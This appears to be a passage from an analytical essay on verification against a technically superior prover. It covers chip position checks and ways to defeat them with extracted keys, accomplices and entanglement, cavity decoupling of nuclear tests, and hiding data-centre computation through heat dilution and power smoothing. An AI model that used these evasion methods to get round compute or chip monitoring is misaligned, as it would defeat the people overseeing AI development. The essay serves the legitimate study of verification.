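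Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip in Shenzhen cannot answer a landmark in Singapore in under 17 milliseconds. A chip in Singapore might take a few milliseconds, most of it spent in network equipment. Fan-Yuan, Shan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Relativistic Position Verification with Coherent States* that delays of this size amount to position errors of hundreds of kilometres, which would ruin a check on a building. They are harmless here because, even with a processing allowance of zero, a five-millisecond reply places the chip within 750 kilometres of the landmark, well short of Shenzhen, and better electronics would not let the prover beat that limit. The margin is much smaller near a border. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometres from China, so a chip there would need a landmark close by and a reply within about a millisecond.

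In *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, Hoefer (2025) criticizes the bill on the grounds that owners could route the signals through proxies or switch the feature off. The objection about proxies is mistaken if the check relies on timing, because a detour through another computer only adds delay. A proxy in Singapore helps a chip in Shenzhen only if the proxy can produce the answer itself, which requires the chip's key. Switching the feature off is an enforcement problem, because the verifier has to decide whether a missing reply means a smuggled chip or a broken network. Hoefer's best argument is that a chip's location doesn't show who is using it or for what. A processor in Singapore could be serving an American company's regional customers, or it could belong to a training cluster run by an intermediary with ties to China, and its replies would take just as long in either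 case.

The obvious way for a prover with superior engineering to cheat is to extract the key from a chip, put a copy in a small box near the landmark, and send the chip anywhere. The box would pass every test. An international agreement that used the same check to track declared chips would have the same weakness.

### Accomplices on both sides

Because the key is the weak point, cryptographers have asked whether a party could prove its position with no key or other credential, a task called position verification. Two verifiers on either side of the claimed position send challenges timed to arrive there together. The prover combines the challenges and replies to both verifiers at once.

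The scheme fails against two accomplices. Suppose the verifiers are 2 kilometres apart and the claimed position is halfway between them. With an honest prover, each verifier's challenge and the reply to it travel 2,000 metres in total, 1,000 each way. Now suppose nobody is at the midpoint, but one accomplice is 300 metres to its left and another is 300 metres to its right. Each verifier's challenge reaches the nearer accomplice after 700 metres. That accomplice keeps a copy and forwards another across the 600-metre gap, so both accomplices have both challenges after 1,300 metres. Each accomplice's reply then travels 700 metres to the nearer verifier, which brings the total to 2,000 metres, the same as for an honest prover.

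Chandran, Goyal and colleagues proved in *Position Based Cryptography* (2009) that no exchange of ordinary messages prevents this attack, even if the accomplices cannot solve hard computational problems. The attack does not break the light-speed limit, so each verifier's timing still shows that something within its radius answered, but the two timings no longer show that it was the same thing. Together they show only that the accomplices are somewhere in the region around and between the verifiers.

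*Towards experimental demonstration of quantum position verification using true single photons* (2025) notes that a secret key repairs the scheme, but the parties need physical contact to set one up. The key helps only while a single device holds it. In the cases that concern a verifier, the prover owns the device and, if it could extract the key, would give copies to both accomplices.

### Challenges that nobody can copy

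The accomplices succeed because each can keep a challenge and also pass it on. Under quantum mechanics, this is impossible for a qubit, the quantum version of a bit, when its state is unknown. A photon can carry a qubit in its polarization, which a sender can set along either an upright or a diagonal pair of axes. Measuring along the sender's pair gives the sender's bit, but measuring along the other pair gives a random result and destroys the original state.

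Adrian Kent first considered using quantum signals for position verification in 2002. *Position-Based Quantum Cryptography* (Buhrman, Chandran and colleagues, 2010) analyses a basic scheme in which one verifier sends a polarized photon and the other sends the choice of axes, or basis, for measuring it. The two signals reach the claimed position at the same time, and an honest prover there measures the photon and reports the resulting bit to both verifiers. An accomplice who intercepts the photon early does not yet know the basis. If the accomplice waits to learn it, their partner's reply will be late, and if they send the photon on to the partner, their own reply will be late.

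Buhrman and colleagues proved that accomplices who share no entanglement pass a round with a probability of at most about 0.89, so their chance of passing a hundred rounds is at most around one in 100,000. However, the verifiers can tolerate only limited errors and losses. May explains that accomplices who always measure along a direction between the two bases are right about 85 percent of the time, so the scheme is useless if honest equipment errs in 15 percent of rounds. If the verifiers allow half the photons to go missing, accomplices can guess the basis and report a lost photon whenever they guess wrong.

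Accomplices who share one entangled pair of particles per round can defeat this check. Measurements on two entangled particles give results that are more strongly correlated than any instructions prepared in advance could make them. Entangled particles cannot carry a message by themselves, but they permit teleportation, in which one party transfers a qubit's state to the other's particle, scrambled in one of four ways, and learns which way. As soon as the photon arrives, the left accomplice teleports its state to the right accomplice. The right accomplice, who has just received the basis, measures at once and gets either the correct bit or its opposite. Each then sends the other one ordinary message, and both learn the correct bit in time to reply.

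Buhrman and colleagues then showed that accomplices who share enough entanglement can break any quantum scheme, however many rounds it has. The attack is consistent with both the light-speed limit and the ban on copying quantum states. It violates the assumption that the prover's accomplices share no entanglement, which is an assumption about their resources.

### The price of an attack

If every scheme can fail, security depends on the attack needing more entanglement than anyone can supply. The original general attack needed entanglement that grew doubly exponentially with the number of qubits in the challenge. Beigi and König (2011), in *Simplified instantaneous non-local quantum computation with applications to position-based cryptography*, reduced this to the order of n·2⁸ⁿ entangled pairs for n qubits, which is still about 10²⁵ pairs for ten qubits. But this is only what the best known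 general attack uses, and a more efficient one may exist. According to May, the strongest lower bounds proved so far on the entanglement an attack needs are proportional to n, unless one assumes unproved mathematical conjectures.

A prover with better theory could exploit a gap that wide, though the gap has recently narrowed in the attackers' favour for an important family of schemes called "f-routing". In these schemes, the verifiers send one qubit and two ordinary n-bit strings, x and y. The prover computes an agreed function f(x, y) and sends the qubit to the verifier indicated by the result. An honest prover handles only one qubit, however long the strings are, and designers hoped that the resources needed to cheat would grow quickly with n. The most efficient attack known to work for every function needed a shared quantum state whose size grew faster than any power of n.

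Bogner (2026), in *Linear entanglement suffices for f-routing*, proved that 2n + 2 entangled pairs are enough for every function, where n is the length of the strings in bits. With 20-bit strings, the attackers need 42 pairs, but one attacker must also send the other about 2.1 million qubits in a single message. That number doubles with each extra bit in the strings, and the older attack still needs fewer resources when messages are counted as well. Even so, a security proof that limits only the attackers' entanglement can no longer cover attackers who have more than a modest amount of it. To cover them, a proof must limit something else, such as how many qubits they can send each other.

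In *Breaking the Bounded Entanglement Barrier for Quantum Position Verification*, Behera and Goyal (2026) tried to make attacks harder by making the time of the challenge unpredictable. The prover stores a qubit, and at a random time one of the two verifiers asks for it back. An honest prover just waits for the request. If two attackers impersonate the prover, the one holding the qubit cannot learn in time that the far verifier has asked for it, so they must teleport it at every moment when the request might come, using up entanglement each time. If time were continuous, no finite supply of entanglement would be enough. In practice, the amount needed grows with the number of moments the verifiers' clocks can distinguish, so better clocks force attackers to use more entanglement.

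This idea is attractive because it lets the weaker party benefit from progress in a technology it already understands, but the proof has two large gaps here. First, it assumes that the accomplices exchange only ordinary messages during the test. Ordinary messages cannot create entanglement, so the accomplices cannot replace the entangled pairs they use up, but they might be able to if they could send each other qubits. Beigi and König had already called this restriction less natural in position-based cryptography. Second, the proven constants are weak, so pushing the attackers' chance of success below one percent would take more than 46 million rounds, or about a year and a half at one second per round.

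### Experiments in 2026

Three teams reported working systems in 2026. Fan-Yuan and colleagues, at the University of Science and Technology of China, used faint laser pulses and hollow-core fibre. *Quantum Position Verification with Remote Untrusted Devices* (Kavuri, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system based on a Bell test, which uses the no-signalling principle to check entangled particles without trusting the quantum equipment. *Loss-Tolerant Quantum Position Verification for Metropolitan Area Networks* (Kon, Bigagli and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the bank JPMorganChase and the company Qunnect that uses only parts anyone can buy.

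| Experiment | Set-up | Where it places the prover | Attackers it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan-Yuan and colleagues | Verifiers 2 km apart | Within 75 m | Fewer than about five qubits per round |
| Kavuri and colleagues | Verifiers 195 m apart | Within a stretch of about 79 m between them | No entanglement, or very little |
| Kon and colleagues | Prover about 60 m from the verifiers | Within 58 m of one verifier and 65 m of the other | The same attack in every round, with limited access to the agreed function |

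All three cautiously treat every nanosecond of delay as possible distance, so a prover with faster electronics would gain nothing. In the Chinese system, signals took about 248 nanoseconds longer than light would have needed, which accounts for the 75 metres. Almost half of that delay was spent looking up the answer in memory.

Kavuri and colleagues set the odds of a false pass at one in 2⁶⁴, and 326 of their 335 runs succeeded. But those odds hold only against attackers whose entanglement averages less than a hundredth of what the experiment's own source supplies. They say that two entangled pairs of the quality their source produces would break this version of the check. Longer challenges would help. With 999 bits from each verifier, attackers holding fewer than eight qubits would need more than 120 quantum operations per trial, though a party that understands physics better than the verifiers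 could presumably manage that.

Kon and colleagues certified a position in 22 minutes, accepting a one percent risk of a false pass. Their proof assumes a limit on how often attackers can consult the function that turns the challenges into a basis. In the experiment, that function was a table with 256 entries, which any real attacker could copy in full beforehand. The team presents the experiment as a demonstration, and larger challenges are possible, but for now an opponent with a good quantum laboratory could defeat any of these systems.

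The Bell-test system removes the need to trust the photon source and detectors, which matters when the prover may have built them. It still needs secure ordinary computers, accurate timing, a shielded measuring station and verifiers who know where their own laboratories are.

### Keeping two provers from conferring

Besides checking where a prover is, a verifier can use the light-speed limit to stop two provers from coordinating their answers, much as police question suspects in separate rooms so that they cannot agree on a story. If the provers are far enough apart and must answer quickly, no message can pass between them in time. Alikhani, Brunner and colleagues (2020) used this limit in *Experimental relativistic zero-knowledge proofs* to let two provers demonstrate a mathematical fact without revealing why it is true.

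The provers had to prove that the 588 points of a certain network can be coloured with three colours so that no two linked points match. Finding such a colouring can be extremely hard, but checking one is easy. The provers number the colours 0 to 2 and split the colouring into two lists of numbers in the same range. Either list looks random by itself, but the two numbers for each point add up to its colour, with 3 counting as 0 and 4 as 1. In each round, each verifier names a link and one of the lists, and asks the prover beside it for that list's numbers at the two ends of the link. If the verifiers name the same link but different lists, they can add the answers and check that the colours differ. If they name the same list and links that share a point, they can check that the provers give the same number for that point. A prover who knew what the other had been asked could invent suitable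 numbers, so both must answer before any signal can pass between them.

| Separation | Time light needs to cross | Time from question to answer | Length of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 390 m | 1,300 ns | 840 ns | About 2 seconds |
| 60 m | 200 ns | 192 ns | About 1 second |

After half a million rounds, provers with no valid colouring would pass with a probability of at most e⁻¹⁰⁰, provided that they share no entanglement. Placing a single accomplice halfway between the verifiers would not help them. At the longer separation, the accomplice would receive both questions after 650 nanoseconds, and its answers would reach the verifiers after 1,300 nanoseconds, compared with the 840 that the honest provers needed.

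The original proof did not cover entangled provers, which can coordinate their answers more closely without exchanging any signal. *Experimental asymmetric relativistic zero-knowledge proofs with unconditional security* (2025) presents a different protocol and proves that it withstands quantum provers. In position verification, by contrast, enough entanglement defeats every scheme. The verifiers here avoid that problem because they choose and measure the separation themselves instead of inferring anyone's location from the answers.

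The verifiers have to trust their clocks. In the 390-metre test, they synchronized by GPS, and the provers answered 460 nanoseconds before a signal carrying the other verifier's question could have reached them. A prover able to shift one verifier's GPS time by more than that could learn the other verifier's question before answering, and the records would still show correct timing. The 60-metre test replaced GPS with a fibre between the verifiers, but its margin was only 8 nanoseconds, the time light takes to travel 2.4 metres.

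### The neutrinos that arrived early

The best-known timing error of this kind involved no cheating. In September 2011, physicists on the OPERA experiment at the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy reported that neutrinos from CERN, 730 kilometres away, were arriving about 60 nanoseconds sooner than light would have. Light takes 2.4 milliseconds to cover that distance, so the neutrinos appeared faster than light by about one part in 40,000. The team had timed thousands of neutrinos and spent months looking for a mistake, and they could not attribute the result to chance.

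Most physicists suspected the apparatus anyway. Relativity had passed a century of tests, and neutrinos from a supernova seen in 1987 had reached Earth within hours of its light after travelling for roughly 168,000 years. At the speed OPERA reported, they would have arrived about four years early. The comparison was not conclusive, because the supernova's neutrinos had far less energy than CERN's, but it made a fault in the timing system the much more likely explanation.

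Early in 2012 the team found that a fibre-optic cable carrying the GPS time signal to the detector's main clock was not fully screwed in. This delayed the signal by about 70 nanoseconds, so the clock ran behind and the neutrinos appeared to arrive early. A smaller error in the clock's oscillator had partly offset the delay. With both errors corrected, the neutrinos travelled at the speed of light to within the uncertainty, and other detectors in the same laboratory gave the same result.

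The physicists searched so hard for a loose cable because their reading was impossible under a law they trusted. A verifier can detect similar faults by placing its own test device at a surveyed distance and checking for replies that would have had to travel faster than light. This works only for faults that also affect the test device. In a check on a prover's chip, a 60-nanosecond error would shift the distance bound by nine metres, but the result would still be physically possible, so nobody would have a reason to inspect the cables.

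## Energy and heat as evidence: explosions, reactors and data centres

Nuclear explosions, reactors and computers all release energy that their owner cannot destroy, so a verifier can look for it as it leaves. Conservation of energy fixes the amount, but not the route by which the energy leaves or the work it does on the way, and a prover can exploit both gaps without breaking any law of physics. The route was the problem in the 1950s, when physicists tried to establish whether anyone could police a ban on nuclear tests, while the bigger problem for data centres is determining what work the energy did.

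### Listening for explosions

In 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain were considering a ban on all nuclear tests. Tests in the air or at sea were fairly easy to detect, but a bomb buried deep enough leaves its radioactive debris in the rock, and only seismic waves get out. That July and August, scientists from eight countries met in Geneva at the Conference of Experts to decide whether a network of instruments could detect secret tests. They had measurements from just one fully contained underground nuclear explosion, the 1.7-kiloton American Rainier test of 1957. A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT, or about 4.2 × 10¹² joules.

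Detecting a blast was easier than telling it from an earthquake. About ten earthquakes a day produce waves comparable to those from the Rainier nuclear test, according to Richards and Zavales's history of the technical dispute, *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (1996). The experts hoped to tell the two apart by the direction in which the ground first moved. An explosion pushes rock outward on all sides, so the first wave should lift the ground at every distant station. An earthquake is a slip along a fault, which should lift the ground at some stations and lower it at others. But background noise often hid the first movement.

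The conference recommended a world network of 160 to 170 posts on land, based on a proposal from the head of the British delegation, William Penney. Penney expected that, when earthquakes were as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion, the network would correctly identify 90 percent of them, and inspectors would visit the sites of the rest. Within months, American negotiators reported that new tests in Nevada had raised the threshold from 5 kilotons to about 20.

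Everyone in the talks accepted that a 5-kiloton bomb releases 5 kilotons of energy, but they disagreed about how much of it becomes seismic waves, which depends on the rock. In 1960 American experts believed that a seismic magnitude of 4.75 meant an explosion of about 20 kilotons. Seismologists later found that this magnitude corresponded to about 10 kilotons in Nevada and only 2.5 kilotons at the main Soviet test site.

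The scientists' interpretations of the data also matched their governments' positions. In late 1959 the two delegations fitted different curves to the same few American explosions. Barth reports in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* that the American curve implied 25,000 earthquakes a year at least as strong as a 1-kiloton test, while the Soviet delegation's final figure was 3,000. The American estimate made policing a test ban look much harder than the Soviet estimate did, and the Soviet government wanted to avoid intrusive inspections.

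### The big hole

In 1959 Albert Latter, a physicist at the American research institute RAND, made the problem worse by showing how a tester could deliberately weaken the waves. Barth traces the idea to a suggestion from Edward Teller, a leading developer of the hydrogen bomb and the best-known opponent of a ban.

In an ordinary underground test, rock closely surrounds the bomb. The blast melts and crushes this rock and drives it outward, which produces strong seismic waves. Latter proposed hanging the bomb in the middle of a large cavity instead. Most of the energy then heats and compresses the gas in the cavity, and the pressure on the walls is far lower. If the pressure is low enough, the rock behaves elastically, springing back instead of deforming permanently, and the waves are much weaker. The bomb releases the same amount of energy, but most of it passes slowly from the hot gas into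 the rock as heat.

Setting off a nuclear explosion in a large underground cavity weakens its seismic waves. Physicists call this "decoupling", and the decoupling factor is how many times weaker the waves become. Latter predicted a factor of about 300, which would make a 300-kiloton explosion look like a one-kiloton explosion if a large enough cavity could be dug. The pressure in the gas depends on the energy divided by the volume, so ten times the yield needs ten times the volume. A one-kiloton explosion a kilometre down in salt needs a spherical cavity about 25 metres in radius.

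Between December 1959 and March 1960, American researchers tested the idea in a series called Cowboy, setting off ordinary explosives in two spherical salt cavities with charges of up to 2,000 pounds. The tests confirmed the principle, but the measured factor was about 120 when the researchers compared explosions in the cavities with packed charges in the same salt. Latter (1960), in *Concealment of Underground Explosions*, kept the figure of 300 because that figure compared a cavity in salt with a packed explosion in tuff, the softer volcanic rock of the Nevada test site. He attributed the remaining factor of two or three to salt producing weaker waves than tuff.

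The Gnome nuclear test in New Mexico in December 1961 cast doubt on this explanation. The 3-kiloton explosion, packed in salt, produced stronger waves than a 5-kiloton explosion in tuff had. Some of the difference came from the rock the waves travelled through, but the result did not support a higher factor for salt.

The only nuclear test in which a cavity almost fully muffled the seismic signal came later. In 1964 the United States set off Salmon, a 5.3-kiloton device, in a salt dome in Mississippi, leaving a cavity with a radius of about 17 metres. In 1966 it set off a second device, Sterling, inside that cavity, with a yield of 0.38 kilotons. Computer models had predicted that the cavity would weaken the seismic signal by a factor of about 125. The National Research Council's report *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) gives the measured factor as about 72, with an uncertainty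 of 8.

The Soviet Union ran a larger test in 1976 at Azgir, in what is now Kazakhstan. It exploded 8 to 10 kilotons in a cavity 74 metres across, created by a 64-kiloton explosion five years earlier. A cavity of that size can fully decouple only about 5 kilotons, so the pressure pushed the salt beyond its elastic limit.

| Explosion | Yield | Predicted factor | Measured factor |
|---|---|---|---|
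| Cowboy, chemical, 1959–60 | Up to about a ton | About 300, relative to tuff | About 120, relative to salt |
| Sterling, 1966 | 0.38 kilotons | About 125 | About 72 |
| Azgir, 1976 | 8–10 kilotons | 50–65, calculated afterwards | 12–15 |

The Azgir result also undermined Latter's more alarming claim that a tester could explode 20 kilotons in a cavity suited to one or two without the proposed network detecting it. Latter based this on some of the Cowboy charges, which were far too big for their cavities but still produced much weaker signals than packed charges. At Azgir, a bomb less than about twice the proper size lost most of the cavity's benefit, and stations as far away as Canada recorded it.

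### Teller, Bethe and the undiscovered cheat

Teller's broader argument, which did not depend on cavities, was that a nuclear test is easy to notice only if the tester carries it out in the most obvious way. In an article reported by TIME's *Beware the Atomic Bootlegger*, he compared the tester to a bootlegger, who has a great advantage over the police, and complained that the Geneva experts had ignored deliberate evasion. *The Goal of Peace* (1960), an Air & Space Forces Magazine article based on a speech by a leading nuclear physicist, follows the same reasoning. The speaker thought there were surely possible weapons that nobody had imagined, and asked how inspection could work when "we do not even know what the inspectors are to inspect".

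Hans Bethe, who had worked out how stars produce their energy, was the leading scientific supporter of a ban. He checked Latter's theory, found it correct, and agreed to present it to the Soviet delegation in 1959. Panofsky (2005) recalls in *An Episode among the Many Contributions of Hans Bethe to Physics* that the Americans chose Bethe because the Soviets knew he wanted a ban and would not suspect him of trying to wreck the talks. The Soviet scientists were stunned, and asked about political motives anyway. In Barth's account, one argued that a big cavity would make no real difference and another that it might strengthen the signal. Richards and Zavales report that the delegation eventually accepted the theory but doubted that it would work in practice.

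Bethe and Teller agreed about the physics but disagreed about how much a possible method of cheating should count against a treaty. Supporters of the ban put more weight on what the cheating would cost. Panofsky chaired a panel on another suggested method, testing bombs in deep space, perhaps behind the moon. Bethe and Teller were both members and endorsed its report. The panel accepted that such tests were feasible, but found that they would take so much money and labour from other Soviet military work that American security might benefit.

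Teller's side had a good point about surprises, since the best method of evasion appeared only months after the experts had declared a control system workable. It was less reliable on how hard evasion would be. The speaker in *The Goal of Peace* thought cavities that could hide up to 20 kilotons would be quite easy to make. When the American government planned a cavity for a 0.1-kiloton shot, it allowed a year and $3.2 million. By 1965 it had spent more than that without starting to build the cavity, even though it didn't need to keep the work secret.

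Unexpected findings also helped the checkers. In the early 1960s seismologists found that explosions produce relatively weak surface waves, which spread along the ground. When an earthquake and an explosion send equally strong waves through the Earth's interior, the earthquake's surface waves are on average more than six times larger. Comparing the two types of wave distinguished earthquakes from explosions far better than the first movement of the ground had. In 1959 the Air Force seismologist Carl Romney had told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from 5-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s, that number had fallen to approximately zero.

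Richards and Zavales conclude that monitoring had reached the standard the United States wanted by the late 1960s, without the Geneva network. That was too late for the negotiators of the 1963 treaty, which banned tests in the air, under water and in space but left underground tests legal. The nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades.

The verifier had an easier task in this case than it would have against a party that understood physics better. The two sides had roughly equal physicists, and the Soviet Union learned about decoupling because the Americans explained it. A party with better physicists would be more likely to discover the next method of evasion first, and would have no reason to announce it.

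### What a cavity cannot hide

Later assessments judged the risk much smaller than Latter had. In 2002 a committee of the National Academies concluded that a country could not be confident of hiding an underground explosion above one or two kilotons. The National Research Council's 2012 appendix called tests of 1 to 10 kilotons muffled by factors of 50 to 100 "not credible" for the countries that concerned the United States. It judged that a cautious evader testing in hard rock would have to stay below half a kiloton.

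A cavity weakens slow seismic waves more than fast ones. For a 10-kiloton explosion, the calculated factor is about 70 for slow vibrations but falls to about 15 at ten vibrations per second, and modern stations near a test site record these faster waves. Even a 70-fold reduction may not hide a test. It would make a one-kiloton explosion look like one of about 15 tons, and the treaty organization's stations can detect an explosion of that size at Novaya Zemlya, the Russian test site in the Arctic.

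Digging the cavity also leaves evidence. The cheapest way to make one in salt is to pump in fresh water and pump out brine, which takes about seven cubic metres of water for each cubic metre of salt. A cavity for a 5-kiloton explosion has a volume of about 200,000 cubic metres, so it needs roughly 1.4 million cubic metres of water, and the tester must dispose of the brine. The ground above may sink enough for radar satellites to detect. After the explosion, hot gas at up to 100 times atmospheric pressure presses against walls that the blast has not melted and sealed, so radioactive xenon is more likely to leak than after an ordinary test.

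Some of these obstacles would hinder a superior physicist less than others. Much of the 2012 argument is that a cheat could not be sure of success. The models that fitted Sterling overestimated the Azgir factor about fourfold, and two of the modellers had subtitled an earlier paper "Simulation is easy. Prediction is difficult!" A country that relied on such models might expect its explosion to go undetected, yet produce a signal detectable across a continent. A prover with much better models could choose the right salt dome, predict how the walls would behave and avoid that mistake, which would remove one of the main deterrents.

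It would still have to remove 200,000 cubic metres of salt and contain the gas. One analysis of Sterling found that a bigger cavity would not have raised the decoupling factor much above 70. In *Estimation of partial decoupling of cavity events* (1993), Garbin took the view that decoupling certainly works and that the difficulty is the expense of the hole. Better mining machines might reduce that expense, but better physics does more to remove the uncertainty than to reduce the expense.

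### How little heat a computation needs

A computer's energy is easier to account for than a bomb's, because nearly all the electricity a computer uses becomes heat. The light that carries data out of a large data centre through optical fibres removes only a negligible amount of energy. A hall of 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips that draws 6 megawatts of electricity must therefore give off 6 megawatts of heat, and a verifier can compare the two measurements.

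A treaty on AI, however, would limit computation, and the verifier has to convert joules into operations. If E is the energy used and ε is the least energy the prover's machines need per operation, the number of operations N satisfies

N ≤ E / ε

Conservation of energy fixes E. The only help physics gives with ε is the Landauer limit, named after Rolf Landauer, who derived it at IBM in 1961. Suppose a memory cell holds a 0 or a 1 with equal probability. It has two possible states, and its entropy is k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Erasing the bit means setting the cell to 0 whatever it held before. Only one state is then possible, so the cell's entropy falls to zero. Total entropy cannot decrease, so the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least k ln 2. At temperature T, this requires the cell to release heat

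Q ≥ kT ln 2

At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, Q is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. In 2012 physicists measured the heat from erasing a one-bit memory, made from a tiny bead in a laser trap, and found that it approached this value when they erased the bit slowly enough.

Real chips are nowhere near the limit. An accelerator that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second at 700 watts, about the rating of an H100, uses

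700 / 10¹⁵ = 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation

An operation here is an addition or multiplication of two numbers, which takes many logic gates and erases many intermediate bits. If it erases 1,000 bits, the Landauer limit for the operation is 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules. The accelerator uses about 240,000 times as much. If a prover's hardware reached that limit, it could match the 5,000 chips on about 14 watts, roughly what a bright LED bulb uses.

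Nobody knows how to build such a machine. If efficiency doubled every two years, closing the gap would take about 36 years. But the verifier needs to know what this prover can build, and thermodynamics allows anything within that range. A prover ten years ahead on the same trend would get 32 times as much computation from each joule as the verifier assumed. Any limit on computation inferred from a power meter therefore depends on an assumption about the prover's engineering, and that assumption is least safe when the prover understands physics better than the verifier.

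The difficulty shrinks if inspectors can confirm that the machines are ordinary accelerators, because ε is then known. That knowledge comes from the inspection, not from thermodynamics. A claim that a site is idle is also easier to test than a claim about how much it computes, but the meter must be sensitive. On ordinary accelerators, one watt that the meter misses supports about 1.4 × 10¹² operations a second, or about 1/700 of one chip's output. On hardware running at the thermodynamic limit, with each operation erasing 1,000 bits, the same watt would do the work of about 350 chips.

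### Computing without erasing

Even the Landauer limit does not set a minimum energy for computing, because it applies only to erasing information. An ordinary logic gate such as AND takes in two bits and puts out one, so its output does not always reveal its inputs. A reversible gate keeps enough information to run backwards. Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed in 1973 that any computation can be done with reversible steps. The machine keeps every intermediate result, copies out the answer, and then runs the calculation in reverse, which clears the intermediate results without erasing information.

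Reversible circuits save energy by moving electric charge gently. Switching a wire abruptly to a voltage V wastes ½CV², where C is its capacitance, meaning how much charge it stores per volt. If the circuit raises the voltage steadily over a time t, much longer than the RC time that the wire's resistance R and capacitance allow for charging, the loss is only about

(RC / t) × CV²

If t is 50 times RC, the circuit loses a twenty-fifth as much energy as it would if it raised the voltage abruptly. It can also recover the stored energy when it lowers the voltage again, whereas an ordinary chip turns that energy into heat.

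In this simple model, making each circuit ten times slower cuts the energy per operation tenfold, but the prover then needs ten times as many circuits to do the same work in the same time. Leakage currents, which waste energy even while a circuit is idle, eventually cancel this reduction. Hiding a large computation from a heat sensor in this way would therefore take many extra chips, which a verifier who tracks chip manufacturing might notice.

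Reversible computing is at an early stage. In 2025 the start-up Vaire Computing demonstrated a test chip that recovers some of the energy its simple circuits use. AI accelerators on sale in 2026 still use conventional logic. For now, reversible computing gives much more reason to distrust claims that thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for computation than to suspect any particular data centre.

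### Watching data centres

The research group Epoch AI uses satellite images to estimate the power capacity of large data centres, partly from their cooling equipment, which must be able to remove the heat produced at full power. These estimates do not show how much of that capacity is in use, because a fan looks much the same from above whether the hall behind it is busy or half empty.

Thermal cameras can show whether machines are running. In 2025 local officials in Memphis said that the AI company xAI was running only 15 of the gas turbines at its data centre there. The Southern Environmental Law Center released thermal images taken from an aircraft and reported that 33 were giving off heat. The turbines stood in the open with hot exhausts, and nobody had tried to disguise them.

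A prover that wanted to hide its heat could dilute or store it. Releasing 6 megawatts into a river flowing at 100 cubic metres a second would warm the water by about 0.014 °C, far less than the change from morning to afternoon. Melting ice absorbs 334 kilojoules per kilogram, so the 10-kilowatt rack in the sealed room could run for an hour by melting about 110 kilograms of it. Like Latter's cavity, the ice absorbs all the energy without letting the usual signal out, but hiding more energy takes more ice, just as it takes a larger cavity. The 6-megawatt hall would melt about 1,550 tonnes a day.

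Some researchers hope to learn what a data centre is computing from changes in its power use. When thousands of chips train a large model, they all calculate at the same time, then wait while they exchange results, so the power rises and falls sharply. Meta reported in 2024 that such swings reached tens of megawatts while it trained its Llama 3 models. Serving many separate users normally produces a smoother pattern, so the swings are evidence of training.

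Data centre engineers have good reason to remove the power swings that training produces, because the swings strain the electricity grid. Engineers from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia have described ways to smooth the load with batteries, with power controls in the chips, or by running useless calculations during the pauses. Each method would also conceal training from a verifier measuring power at the grid connection. An operator could defend any of them as ordinary good practice and would need no unusual knowledge of physics to use them.

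Total power is harder to disguise than the pattern of its use. A verifier who has found every power supply and knows the types of chip can still infer that a site drawing 6 megawatts is not running many more than 5,000 H100s at full power. The verifier cannot tell from the meter or the cooling water what the chips are calculating.

### Particles that no wall can stop

Nuclear reactors give the verifier much better evidence, because the operator cannot stop some of their energy from leaving as antineutrinos, which are almost massless particles that very rarely interact with anything. When a uranium or plutonium nucleus splits, the fragments have too many neutrons to be stable. They turn neutrons into protons by beta decay, and each decay releases an antineutrino. A fission leads to about six antineutrinos on average, so a reactor producing one gigawatt of heat emits roughly 2 × 10²⁰ every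 second.

Shielding antineutrinos is not feasible. An antineutrino of typical detectable energy would travel through roughly 20 light-years of water, on average, before undergoing the reaction that most detectors rely on. Even a party that understands physics better than the checker would have to build the shield out of matter, and experimenters have measured how antineutrinos interact with matter well enough to rule out any material that would help.

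The same weakness makes them hard to catch. Detectors usually contain a liquid rich in hydrogen. Occasionally, an antineutrino hits a proton and produces a neutron and a positron, the electron's antiparticle. The positron causes a flash of light at once, and another flash follows some tens of microseconds later when a nucleus captures the neutron. For a reactor with a thermal power of P gigawatts and a detector of M tonnes at a distance of d metres, the number of reactions is about

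1,400 × P × M × (25 / d)² per day

A detector records only some of these antineutrinos. Over long distances, the number it records also falls because some change into types it cannot register.

| Detector | Reactor's thermal power | Distance | Reactions, before losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 tonne | 3 gigawatts | 25 m | About 4,200 a day |
| 1,000 tonnes | 1 gigawatt | 25 km | About 1.4 a day |
| 1 million tonnes | 50 megawatts | 1,000 km | About 16 a year |

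American physicists tested the close-range case in the 2000s at the San Onofre power station in California. Their detector held about two thirds of a tonne of liquid and stood 25 metres from the core. It could detect a shutdown within five hours and measure changes in the reactor's power to within 3.5 percent over a week.

Searching a whole country for a hidden reactor is much harder. A 50-megawatt reactor, large enough to make plutonium for weapons, would cause fewer than 20 reactions a year in a million-tonne detector 1,000 kilometres away. Other reactors and natural radioactivity in the Earth would cause thousands a year. The largest liquid detector of this kind, JUNO in southern China, began taking data in 2025 and holds only 20,000 tonnes of liquid. The method therefore suits reactors whose position the verifier already knows, or suspects to within a few tens of kilometres.

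A prover might still want to imitate antineutrinos so that it could shut a reactor down early and remove plutonium while pretending the reactor was running normally. A radioactive source a metre from the detector could in principle replace a 3-gigawatt reactor 25 metres away, but it would need around 3 × 10¹⁷ suitable decays a second. That would require millions of curies of material, which would give off tens of kilowatts of heat beside the verifier's instrument.

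Imitating the detector's signal would be much easier. A fast neutron can produce both flashes, the first when it hits a proton hard enough and the second when a nucleus captures it. A hidden neutron source could therefore make an idle reactor appear to be running. The verifier's best defence is to surround the detector with a few metres of water, which stops most neutrons but lets almost all antineutrinos through.

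The check is strongest against a prover that falsely claims its reactor is off, because the prover can't hide the signal without tampering with the detector. It is weaker against a small secret reactor beside a large declared one. A 50-megawatt reactor next to a 3.4-gigawatt one adds about 1.5 percent to the signal, less than the San Onofre detector could resolve in a week.

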